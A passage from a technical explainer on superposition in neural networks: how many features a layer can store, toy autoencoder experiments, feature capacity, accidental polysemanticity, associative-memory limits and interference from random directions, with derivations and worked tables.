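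Features of varying strength can share a unit in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues give a formula that packs two numbers x and y, each from 0 up to but not including 1, into one. It multiplies x by a whole number Z, rounds down, adds y, and divides by Z. With Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, this gives (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. Multiplying by 3 again gives 1.2. The fractional part is exactly y, and the whole part places x between 1/3 and 2/3. Guessing the middle of that interval leaves an average squared error of 1/108 on x, compared with 1/12 for a code that keeps only y and guesses the average of x. A ReLU network can only approximate the sudden jumps of rounding down with steep slopes, but even with fairly wide slopes the scheme did better than keeping one number or averaging the two.

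These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that models mostly avoid such codes, and they list the question as open. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports a similar code in small recurrent networks trained to read a sequence one item at a time and then reproduce it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, learned to mark an item's position by the size of its contribution rather than by its direction, so one can recover the sequence by decoding and removing one item at a time. Networks with 128 units or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position. This suggests that a shortage of units can push training towards such codes, although these networks spread theirs over dozens of units rather than one.

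### Precision and errors

If a unit could hold a real number with unlimited precision, it could carry any number of on/off features. Shi and colleagues therefore count distinguishable values. If a unit ranges from −R to R and two values must differ by at least δ to be told apart, it has at most 1 + 2R/δ levels, and m units together have at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^m

combinations. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, one unit has 201 levels. Seven on/off features have 128 combinations and eight have 256, so the limit is seven. Improving the precision tenfold, to 2,001 levels, raises it only to ten. For comparison, bfloat16, a number format common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, just enough for a powers-of-two code with eight features.

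Sparsity lets a unit carry more features because it has fewer combinations to distinguish. 201 levels might suffice for 19 features if at most two can be on at once, and for 200 features if at most one can be on. In the second case, each feature could have a different weight. But this works only if every feature has a fixed strength. Otherwise, a feature with weight 0.8 at half strength gives the same h as a feature with weight 0.4 at full strength.

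Codes that use fine distinctions are also fragile. Suppose only the feature with weight 4 is on in the three-feature code, so h = 4, and an error of −0.6 reduces h to 3.4. The nearest level is 3, which means that the other two features are on and this one is off, so all three readings are wrong. With ten features, a slip from 512 to 511 reverses all ten readings, though a slip of one level reverses about two on average. If the ten-feature code has to fit between 0 and 1, its levels are about 0.001 apart, and an error of just over 0.0005 is enough to cause a slip of one level. The same error in the two-feature code with opposite signs would change a reading of 1 to 0.9995.

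A ReLU network also can't avoid the problem by rounding perfectly, because its output changes continuously. Between two levels, the reading of a feature must pass through every value from 0 to 1. *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) makes the zone of wrong readings as narrow as desired by increasing the size of the weights, without adding any.

Spacing the weights more widely helps in part. *Three Quantization Regimes* uses powers of three instead of powers of two. With weights 1, 3 and 9, the largest value without the third feature is 4 and the smallest with it is 9, a gap of 5 compared with 1 in the binary code. But the values now range from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 7, and the feature with weight 1 still has a gap of only 1.

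### Three features in two units

Two units can carry three features without relying on fine distinctions between activation values. The features can be represented by three directions of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, as in the earlier example with red, green and blue. The inner product of any two is then −1/2. If one feature is active at strength t, its own readout gives t and the other two give −t/2, which a ReLU sets to zero. This recovers the feature exactly at every strength, without a bias term.

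| Features on | Probability | Reading of each feature that is on | Reading of each feature that is off | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1 − p)³ | – | 0 | 0 |
| one | 3p(1 − p)² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| two | 3p²(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| three | p³ | 0 | – | 3 |

The average total error is 1.5p²(1 + p). Two units could also hold three features by giving one feature its own unit and storing the other two in the second unit with opposite signs, which gives an error of 2p². The triangle has a lower error when p is below 1/3.

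A better readout could correct the errors in only one of the last two rows. If at most two features can be on, it could recover both, as with the colours. But three equally strong features cancel to exactly zero, the same result as an input with nothing active, so no readout can separate these two cases. As Shi and colleagues note, the error grows without limit as the common strength increases. In the one-unit code, two active features were enough to cause such a collision. For large layers, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) finds that the width needed to represent every feature grows with the number active at once.

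### Responding to many stimuli

Much larger numbers appear in work on how many stimuli a single neuron can recognise. *High-dimensional brain* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2017) models a brain cell as an artificial neuron. A stimulus is a list of n numbers, and the neuron responds if the inner product of this list with its weights exceeds a threshold. The neuron is selective for a chosen set of stimuli if it responds to all of them and to none of M background stimuli.

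To make a neuron selective for one stimulus, they point its weights in the direction of that stimulus. If the stimuli are random points in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the chance that the neuron ignores the entire background is at least

[1 − ½(1 − r²)^(n/2)]^M,

where r is the threshold divided by the length of the weight vector. For 1,000 background stimuli and r = 0.91, this is 93% with 10 inputs and 99.999% with 20. Nearly all neurons in their simulations were selective from about 20 inputs onwards.

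When a unit responds to several chosen stimuli, its weights point towards their average. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With five chosen stimuli, each therefore has an inner product of about 1/√5, or 0.45, with a weight vector of length 1, while background stimuli stay near zero. The inner product falls as more stimuli are chosen, so more inputs are needed to keep the background below it. Against 1,000 background stimuli, Tyukin and colleagues needed about 120 inputs for two chosen stimuli and more than 400 for five. They acknowledge that their thresholds were not the best possible, so fewer inputs would be enough.

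This is consistent with the limit of two features for a ReLU readout. The neuron's response is about the same for each of the five stimuli, so a later layer can detect from it that one of the five was present, but not which. The information that distinguishes them is in the n inputs and is lost in the neuron's output. A neuron can therefore respond selectively to many unrelated things and still carry only one readable feature, which here is "one of these five".

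Tyukin and colleagues also assume that the stimuli to be recognised reach the neuron one at a time, except while it is learning to associate the chosen stimuli, which may then arrive together. Features in a network layer are usually active together, and their contributions to the inner product add up. With 400 inputs, one background stimulus typically shifts the inner product by about 0.05, far below a threshold of 0.44. Thirty at once typically shift it by about 0.27, and would push it past the threshold roughly 5% of the time even when none of the chosen stimuli is present.

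## When does training make features share neurons?

The codes in the last section used hand-chosen weights, and training may produce quite different ones. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, so they knew the correct value of every feature on every input. In these networks, whether features share neurons depends on how rare they are, how much each one affects the loss and which of them occur together. Later work found that features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, even when the network has more neurons than features.

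### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This one passes the input through a bottleneck of m numbers, fewer than the d features. Training repeats four steps.

1. A program draws the d feature values. Each is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the rest.
2. The network multiplies each value by its feature's direction and adds up the results, giving the bottleneck vector h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …
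3. For each feature, the network takes the inner product of h with that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Output i is ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ).
4. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and biases to lower it.

The network uses the same direction to write a feature into the bottleneck and to read it out (the weights are "tied"), so each feature has one clear direction. Tying also means that a feature active alone comes out multiplied by the squared length of its direction, so the length ends up near 1 for a feature that the network stores and near 0 for one that it drops. The bias lets the network output the average value of a dropped feature, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference.

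For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. It stored the m most important features and dropped the others, whatever the sparsity.

### From right angles to pentagons

The smallest demonstration has five features of unequal importance and a bottleneck of two numbers. When all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is active with probability p = 0.2, Elhage and colleagues found that the network represents the four most important features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth. At p = 0.1, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

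In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the least important of the stored features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed much the same pattern.

With five features and p = 0.5, two or more features are active on 81% of inputs and exactly one on 16%. At p = 0.1, the figures are 8% and 33%. As features become rarer, the loss therefore depends more on inputs with a single active feature. On those inputs, only positive inner products between directions cause errors, because the ReLU removes negative readings. Training therefore spreads the directions apart. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another.

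In a pentagon, each direction has an inner product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two directions farther away. When one feature is active at strength 1, the output for each neighbour is therefore about 0.31 when it should be 0. A bias of −0.45, with directions about 20% longer, would reduce the neighbours' outputs to 0 and still return 1 for the active feature. But a feature at strength 0.5 would then return only 0.28. Training ends with a weaker bias, which leaves some of the error in the neighbours' outputs but distorts weak features less.

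### The phase diagram

To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They call the resulting map a phase diagram, by analogy with physics. It has regions where the network drops the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores the two with opposite signs.

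Leaving out the bias, we can calculate where the borders should lie. Suppose the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1. Dropping it costs I × p/3, as before. Opposite signs cost p²/3 for two equally important features, half of it for each, so here they cost (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is cheaper when

p < 2I/(1 + I).

For I = 0.5, p has to be below 0.67. For I = 0.1, it has to be below 0.18. Unequal features therefore have to be rarer before they share, because the important one suffers from every collision and the other brings little benefit. (At high p, the averaging solution that McGrath found is better still for features of similar importance, and this comparison omits it.)

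Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p, but the arrangement with the lowest loss switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. This is why the borders in the trained networks are sharp.

Elhage and colleagues drew a second diagram for three features in two dimensions. Their theoretical version left out the triangle, in which all three features overlap. The omission makes no difference for three equally important, rare features, because the triangle has a slightly higher loss than giving one feature its own dimension and pointing the other two in opposite directions. Two features that are active together add 1/8 to the loss on average if their directions are 120 degrees apart and 1/3 if they are opposite. But the triangle has three pairs that can interfere and the other arrangement has only one, so the total losses are about 3p²/8 and p²/3. The triangle did better in the last section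 because those features were strictly on or off. The best arrangement thus depends on how a feature's strength varies as well as on how often it is active.

### Feature capacity

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. For feature i it is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ·w₁)² + (wᵢ·w₂)² + … + (wᵢ·w_d)²].

The sum in the denominator includes the feature's inner product with itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap with other features lowers that capacity. A dropped feature counts as having a capacity of 0. For directions of length 1, the numerator is 1, so the capacities for common shapes are easy to calculate.

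| Arrangement | Squared inner products with the other directions | Capacity | Total over the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite pair | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 |
| triangle | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 | 2 |
| tetrahedron | 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 | 3 |
| pentagon | 0.095, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 | 1/(1 + 3/2) = 2/5 | 2 |

In each case the total equals the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. It can never be greater. To prove this, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, offer a convenient starting point. They collect the directions into an m-by-m matrix F = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + …, which turns the denominator of Cᵢ into wᵢᵀFwᵢ. If F has an inverse, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

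(wᵢ·wᵢ)² ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ),

and dividing by the denominator gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Summed over all the features, the right-hand side is the trace of F⁻¹F, the m-by-m identity matrix, which is m. If the directions span fewer than m dimensions, the same argument inside that smaller space gives a lower limit.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that if the features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the feature and its plain inner-product readout. This agrees with the earlier result that a linear readout of an opposite pair explains half of each feature's variance. A ReLU readout does far better. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes the geometry of the directions and doesn't by itself determine how accurately a network can read a feature.

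### Plateaus at 1 and 1/2

Elhage and colleagues tested how capacity changes as features become rarer, using 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the directions, then divided 30 by the result to get the average number of dimensions per feature. As p decreased, this average fell unevenly. It stayed near 1, then near 1/2 over a wide range, before dropping further.

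The plateau at 1 is the dense regime, where the network stores as many features as it has dimensions. The plateau at 1/2 consists of opposite pairs. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all have zero or negative inner products with one another, and m opposite pairs reach this limit. With up to 2m features, a single active feature causes no errors, so the loss from sharing is of order p². With more than 2m, some inner products must be positive, so even a single active feature can produce false readings. The added loss from packing in another feature therefore jumps at exactly two features per dimension.

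Scherlis and colleagues add a reason why capacities take particular fractions. If the total reaches its limit of m, the directions must divide into groups, each at right angles to the others. The capacities within a group must add up to a whole number and be proportional to the squared lengths of the directions. In the toy autoencoder, the tied readout keeps these lengths similar, so the features in a group have nearly equal capacities. Two features in one dimension get 1/2 each, and five in two dimensions get 2/5. For a feature's capacity to change from 1/2 to 0.55, the length of its direction would have to change or the feature would have to leave its pair.

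When Elhage and colleagues plotted the features individually, they found clusters at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 (the last is eight features at the corners of a twisted cube in three dimensions). During training, features jumped between such values, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. The researchers suspect that some of this regularity is specific to the toy model. In another experiment, with five features in a plane, making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. Below a certain frequency, the rare feature disappeared and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs.

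### The fourth-moment threshold

Scherlis and colleagues studied a different toy network, simple enough to solve exactly. The network must compute the weighted sum of squares y = v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent and have an average of 0. Each of the m neurons squares the inner product of the input with its own weights, and the output is the sum of the neurons plus a bias. If two features share a neuron, squaring their sum produces a product term f₁f₂ that isn't in the target.

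With the variance of every feature scaled to 1, and the best bias, the average loss is

(κ − 1) × [sum over i of (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)²] + 2 × [sum over i ≠ j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²].

Here κ is the normalised fourth moment, the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f². It is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first part of the loss penalises giving a feature the wrong weight, and the second penalises the unwanted products. As κ grows, the first penalty grows relative to the second, and representing more features becomes worth the interference.

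How much a feature gains from a little more capacity decides whether it shares. If its capacity is C and its direction has the best length for that capacity, the loss falls at the rate

2 × [(κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)C + 2)]².

For κ above 3, this rate decreases as C grows. Each additional unit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before, so it is better to spread capacity over several features. For κ below 3, the rate increases with C, so it is best to complete one feature before starting another, and sharing never helps. At exactly 3, the rate is constant and both choices are equally good.

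Suppose a feature f is +1 or −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both f² and f⁴ equal 1 when the feature is active, so both averages are p and κ = p/p² = 1/p. Sharing a neuron therefore lowers the loss only when p is below 1/3. The losses for two such features with importance 1 and a single neuron confirm this.

| p | κ | Loss if the neuron carries one feature | Loss if both share it equally |
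|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.00 | 3.27 |

The threshold for this network is always κ = 3, but the corresponding value of p depends on how the active values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between a negative and a positive limit, κ is 9/(5p) and sharing helps when p is below 0.6. If they follow a bell curve, κ is 3/p and sharing helps at any p below 1. Features with occasional very large values have a high κ even if they are often active.

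Above the threshold, a feature's share of the dimensions also depends on its importance. The most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. For six features and three neurons with κ = 10, Scherlis and colleagues' formulas imply that a feature gets its own dimension once it is 1.9 times as important as each of the other five, and none when it is less than 0.32 times as important. As κ falls to 3, both limits move to 1 and the middle range disappears.

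The diagrams of the two toy models are broadly similar, but capacity in the quadratic network changes smoothly across the shared range, with no plateau at 1/2. The features that share neurons in this network form one large group, so each neuron mixes many of them under any rotation of the axes. The autoencoder's small groups are easier to interpret because a suitable rotation leaves only a few features on each axis. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of their network with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, and found diagrams of the same general shape, but the exact value of 3 holds only for the quadratic network with independent features.

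### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Two on/off features that never occur together can share a dimension with opposite signs and cause no error. If they always occur together, they cancel whenever they are present, and the error is as large as if the network had dropped both.

Two features that always occur together do better with the equal weights of McGrath's averaging solution, 0.71 each. When both are on, h = 1.41, and each readout returns the correct value, 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Half of that value comes from the other feature, so the interference contributes to the correct reading.

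Elhage and colleagues trained networks on groups of features that were always active together and on groups where only one feature could be active at a time. Mutually exclusive features tended to end up in opposite directions. Features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room and close together if there wasn't. With very little room, the network stored only their sum and lost the difference between them.

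*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* extends this to correlations in real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues used the same ReLU autoencoder, but their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the" and "of". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of text. Words that occur together ended up near each other. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because January, for example, appears more often with February or December than with August.

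Words about the Beatles provide the clearest evidence that overlap can help. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network's reconstruction explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the passages with "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than when it appeared alone, because the other words raised the output for "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU usually kept that output at zero.

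The months are less convincing evidence. A linear readout recovered them almost perfectly (98% of the variance), although no two of their directions were at right angles. But a 1,000-dimensional layer has ample room for twelve directions to overlap and still be separable, so this result alone doesn't show that the overlap was useful.

Prieto and colleagues expect helpful overlap mainly in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about d, the number of features. Reconstructing correlated features from what they have in common needs a total of only m, the number of dimensions. In a test with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, the network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and arranged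 the features in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. Both mechanisms can operate in the same layer. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout passed their test for 522 of the most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. No theory yet fully explains when each mechanism dominates.

This complicates counting features. If "Beatles" is readable only when related words surround it, the layer is partly inferring the word from its context. A network trained on independent features can't infer one feature from the others, so the limits on how many features it can represent may be too strict for correlated features.

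### Features on neurons

The toy autoencoder's bottleneck has no ReLU, so one could rotate its axes freely, and features there share dimensions rather than neurons with an activation function. To study such neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained the network with ten features and five neurons. Training often got stuck in poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 networks for each sparsity level and kept the best.

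When features were frequent, each neuron carried a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons carried several, and at intermediate frequencies there were both kinds of neuron. A weakness of the experiment is that copying the input does not require a ReLU in the middle. If the layer has its own biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU has no effect.

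### Sharing by accident

In all these experiments, the network has fewer neurons than features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues describe another cause of shared neurons in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper. They trained a similar autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features and still found neurons that carried two features, which they call incidental polysemanticity.

Features can come to share a neuron because of the network's random initial weights. At the start, each feature has a small weight to every neuron. Training increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while a penalty on neuron activations shrinks all weights at the same fixed rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature has one neuron left, usually the one to which it had the largest initial weight. Two features can easily have their largest weight on the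 same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's readout, and the resulting error pushes the weaker feature off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false reading, so there is no error and both features stay.

The expected number of such pairs, and so of shared neurons, is about d²/(4m). There are about d²/2 pairs of features, each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron, and half of the pairs that do have opposite signs. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, and the experiments followed this trend closely.

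Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, mentions a related proposal by Marshall and Kirchner that random disturbances during training, such as dropout (switching off random neurons), lead to redundant copies of features and so to polysemantic neurons.

The basic experiment probably exaggerates the effect because each training input contained a single active feature, so two features with opposite signs never collided. If they sometimes occurred together, every collision would produce an error, and training would favor separating them. For very rare features, these errors may be too rare to matter, since at p = 0.001 two independent features coincide on average once in a million inputs.

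### Telling the two causes apart

Adding neurons reduces sharing whether it comes from a shortage of neurons or from accident, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that more phrases had their own neuron in a model with many more neurons fits both explanations. But sharing due to a shortage should end once there are enough neurons for every feature, while accidental sharing falls only in proportion to 1/m. With 1,000 features, the estimate above gives 250 accidental pairs for 1,000 neurons and still 25 for 10,000.

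Total capacity is a sharper test when the feature directions are known. In a crowded layer, the capacities add up to about m, the number of neurons. If a layer with 256 features and 256 neurons had 64 accidental pairs, those 128 features would occupy only 64 dimensions. The other 128 features would occupy one dimension each, so the total would be 192, leaving 64 dimensions idle.

One could also take two features that share a neuron and move one of them to an idle neuron. If they shared the neuron by accident, the loss should stay the same, or fall if the features sometimes occur together. If there are too few neurons, none is idle, and moving the feature to another neuron damages whatever that neuron already represented.

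Retraining from new random weights is a less decisive test. Accidental pairs should change from run to run, but so should pairs of independent, equally important features in a crowded layer, because nothing favours one pairing over another. If the same features keep sharing a neuron, that is evidence against pure accident. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones end up together.

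Most of these tests are hard to apply to a trained language model because the number of features and their directions are both unknown. A larger model may also learn more features, so it may still have too few neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that listing what each neuron responds to doesn't establish how many features there are or whether their directions overlap. Showing that a layer has too few neurons requires reading more than m distinct features from it.

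## How does sparsity limit the number of features?

Interference grows with the number of active features, so a layer's readouts start to fail when features are active more often or when the layer holds more of them. Probability theory gives a fair estimate of where this happens. The simplest case is a single neuron that is either on or off.

### How full a neuron gets

Suppose r features use the same neuron, and the neuron turns on whenever at least one of them is active. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, then all r are absent with probability (1 − p)^r. The neuron is therefore on with probability

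q = 1 − (1 − p)^r.

A neuron carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time, and little when it is nearly always on or nearly always off. Setting q to 1/2 gives r ≈ 0.69/p for small p, where 0.69 approximates the natural logarithm of 2. The table shows the case p = 0.01.

| Features using the neuron (r) | Neuron is on | Information carried |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of the time | 0.46 bits |
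| 69 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 200 | 87% | 0.57 bits |
| 300 | 95% | 0.28 bits |

If the neuron is on, the probability that any particular one of the 69 features is active rises only from 1% to 2%, so one bit is not enough to identify the active feature. A later layer has to combine several neurons to do that.

### Combining several neurons

Let each feature turn on six neurons, and let the readout count the feature as present only if all six are on. A ReLU can do this by adding the six activations and subtracting 5. An active feature always passes the test. An absent one passes it if other features happen to have turned on all six of its neurons. If each neuron also serves 12 other features, the chance of such a false alarm is

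[1 − (1 − p)¹²]⁶.

In a layer of 600 neurons, this scheme stores 1,300 features. At p = 0.02, each neuron is on 22% of the time and the false-alarm rate is 0.01%. About 26 features are active on a typical input, and there is about one false alarm every eight inputs. At p = 0.1, each neuron is on 72% of the time and the false-alarm rate is 14%. About 130 features are then active on a typical input, with about 160 false alarms, so most of the features that the readout marks as active are not.

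The formula assumes that features are active independently and that the states of the six neurons are independent. The second assumption fails if two features share several neurons. In the extreme case where two features use the same six neurons, each triggers the other's readout whenever it is active. At p = 0.02, this alone produces a false-alarm rate of 2%, 200 times the figure above.

Six neurons per feature is an arbitrary choice. More neurons per feature make the test stricter, but they also fill up the layer. With c neurons per feature and k active features, a neuron is off with probability of about e^(−kc/m), and the false-alarm rate is q^c. Eliminating c gives

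ln(false-alarm rate) = −(m/k) × ln(q) × ln(1 − q).

The product of the two logarithms is largest at q = 1/2, so the best code again keeps each neuron on half the time. (Computer scientists use this code under the name Bloom filter.) The false-alarm rate is then 2^(−c). For fewer than one false alarm among d features, c has to be about log₂ d, which allows

k ≈ 0.48 m / ln d

features to be active together. With 4,096 neurons and 100,000 features, k is about 171, and each feature uses about 17 neurons.

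This scheme needs neurons that saturate. An ordinary ReLU neuron would output 3 if three of its features were active, so the sum over a feature's neurons could reach the required total even if some of those neurons were off.

### Older results on associative memory

The half-full rule appeared decades earlier in work on associative memories, which store patterns in the connections between neurons and reproduce a pattern when given a cue. In the version David Willshaw and colleagues described in 1969, every connection is either on or off. Storing a pair of patterns turns on each connection from an active neuron in the cue to an active neuron in the pattern to be recalled.

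*Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) summarises the capacity calculation. If each pattern has M active neurons out of N, storing one pair of patterns turns on a given connection with probability M²/N². After L independent pairs, the connection is on with probability 1 − (1 − M²/N²)^L, which is the shared-neuron formula with M²/N² in place of p and L in place of r. Half the connections are on after about 0.69 × N²/M² pairs. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, that is about 6,900 pairs, and recalling a pattern activates about one neuron that doesn't belong to it. With M = 100, the number falls to about 69 pairs. In the ideal case, this memory holds about 0.69 bits per connection.

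For memories with graded connections, a common formula comes from Tsodyks and Feigelman (1988). If a fraction a of the neurons is active in each pattern, the number of patterns per neuron is

C / (a × |ln a|),

with C typically between 0.1 and 0.2. At a = 0.1 this gives between 0.4 and 0.9 patterns per neuron, and at a = 0.01 between 2 and 4. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) tested seven learning rules and found that the formula fits all of them well, with a different C for each. For the Willshaw rule the fitted C was 0.37, close to the 0.35 that Palm had derived in 1980 for very sparse patterns.

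Counting patterns exaggerates the benefit of sparsity, because a sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015) compares two networks with N neurons. One sparse model has a capacity on the order of N²/(ln N)² patterns, while the standard Hopfield network, whose patterns have about half their neurons active, has a capacity of N/(2 ln N). For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants, that is roughly 21,000 patterns against 72. But a sparse pattern with ten active neurons contains only about 78 bits, compared with up to 1,000 for a dense one.

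These figures don't apply directly to superposition. An associative memory stores its patterns in the weights and recalls them one at a time, and its *a* measures neuron sparsity. A layer in superposition has to represent all its active features in one activation vector, so the number of features active at once matters much more.

### Noise from random directions

In the additive model, neurons do not saturate, and each feature can spread over all m neurons in the layer. Suppose the d feature directions are random and have length 1. Each entry of a direction is then about 1/√m in size, so the inner product of two directions is a sum of m terms, each about 1/m in size with a random sign. These terms mostly cancel, so the inner product is typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 neurons.

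If k features are active at strength 1, each of them adds an error of about this size to every other readout. The errors have random signs too, so they add up to about

√(k/m)

rather than k/√m. (If the strengths differ, the sum of their squares takes the place of k.)

Now let a readout count a feature as present if the inner product exceeds one half. An absent feature should read 0 and an active one 1, so an error occurs when the noise exceeds one half in the wrong direction. The noise closely follows a bell curve, for which the chance of this is at most e^(−m/(8k)). With d readouts, the expected number of errors is at most d × e^(−m/(8k)), which stays below 1 as long as

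k < m / (8 ln d).

For m = 4,096 and d = 100,000, the limit is 44 active features. It is somewhat cautious because the exponential overestimates the tail of a bell curve. The bell curve itself gives these numbers:

| Active features (k) | Typical noise | Expected false alarms among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| 44 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 69 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1,200 |

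The noise rises slowly, but the false alarms multiply quickly. At k = 100 there are almost as many false alarms as active features.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a rigorous version. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed independently of them, then 8k ln(2d/δ) neurons are enough to keep every error below one half, except with probability δ. If we allow a 10% chance of failure, 4,096 neurons can handle 35 active features. The proof covers any feature strengths between −1 and 1. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 neurons, the observed failure rate approached the bell-curve estimate as failures became rare. Vompa also points out that normalising the activation vector, as language models do, doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the interference by the same factor.

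Other noise in the activations uses up part of the same margin, because the variances of independent errors add. If this noise is 0.05 in each readout, the limit falls from 44 active features to 34.

The limit is far lower if the readouts must also measure each feature's strength accurately. To keep every readout within ε of the correct value, k has to be below about mε²/(2 ln d). With ε = 0.5, this gives the same limit of 44, but with ε = 0.1, the limit is 1. The readouts from a layer this crowded can therefore show which of many features are present, but only roughly how strong they are.

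### When the layer is full

On average k = dp, and substituting this into the limit gives

d ln d = m / (8p).

This is the number of features at which the layer is full. For 4,096 neurons:

| Probability that a feature is active (p) | Features when full (d) | Active at once (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 770 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,900 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 47,500 | 48 |
| 0.0001 | 397,000 | 40 |

Making features ten times rarer lets the layer hold about eight times as many. The increase is less than tenfold because more readouts create more chances for an error, so fewer features can be active at once. Doubling the number of neurons nearly doubles the number of features the layer can hold.

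In the top row, random directions store fewer features than the layer has neurons. Giving each feature its own neuron would be better there, since it would store 4,096 features without interference. The two arrangements store the same number of features when p is about 1.5%. The formula is therefore not an upper limit for frequent features. For example, with 100 neurons and 100 features, the formula gives a limit of two active features at once, but all 100 can be active if their directions are at right angles.

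The number of active features, k, also varies from input to input. If k averages 44, it exceeds 57 on about one input in 40, and on those inputs the bell curve predicts roughly one false alarm or more. Correlated features make k vary more, so a layer that represents them needs a larger margin.

### Typical and largest overlaps

A faulty argument also leads to the limit m/(8 ln d). The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many points into few dimensions, suggests that d directions can coexist with overlaps of at most about √(8 ln d/m), which is 0.15 for 100,000 features and 4,096 neurons. The mistake is to take this maximum as the typical noise from each active feature. If it were, k active features would cause noise of 0.15 × √k, and keeping the noise below the signal of 1 would again require k < m/(8 ln d).

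But 0.15 describes the largest overlaps, and the typical overlap is about ten times smaller. With the typical value of 1/√m, the same requirement becomes k < m, which is far too weak. At k = m, the noise on a typical readout is as large as the signal, and about 31% of absent features would read above one half. The argument from the largest overlaps gives the same formula as the correct derivation only by coincidence. In the correct derivation, the logarithm comes from the number of readouts, since 100,000 of them have to avoid an error at the same time, and the factor of 8 comes from the threshold of one half.

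### Room for directions

As a layer gains neurons, the number of directions that fit into it grows much faster than the number of features that can be active together. In a layer of m neurons, random directions can all have overlaps below a chosen size μ as long as there are fewer than about e^(mμ²/4) of them, so doubling the number of neurons squares this number. For μ = 0.1, this guarantees 28,000 directions with 4,096 neurons and 780 million with 8,192.

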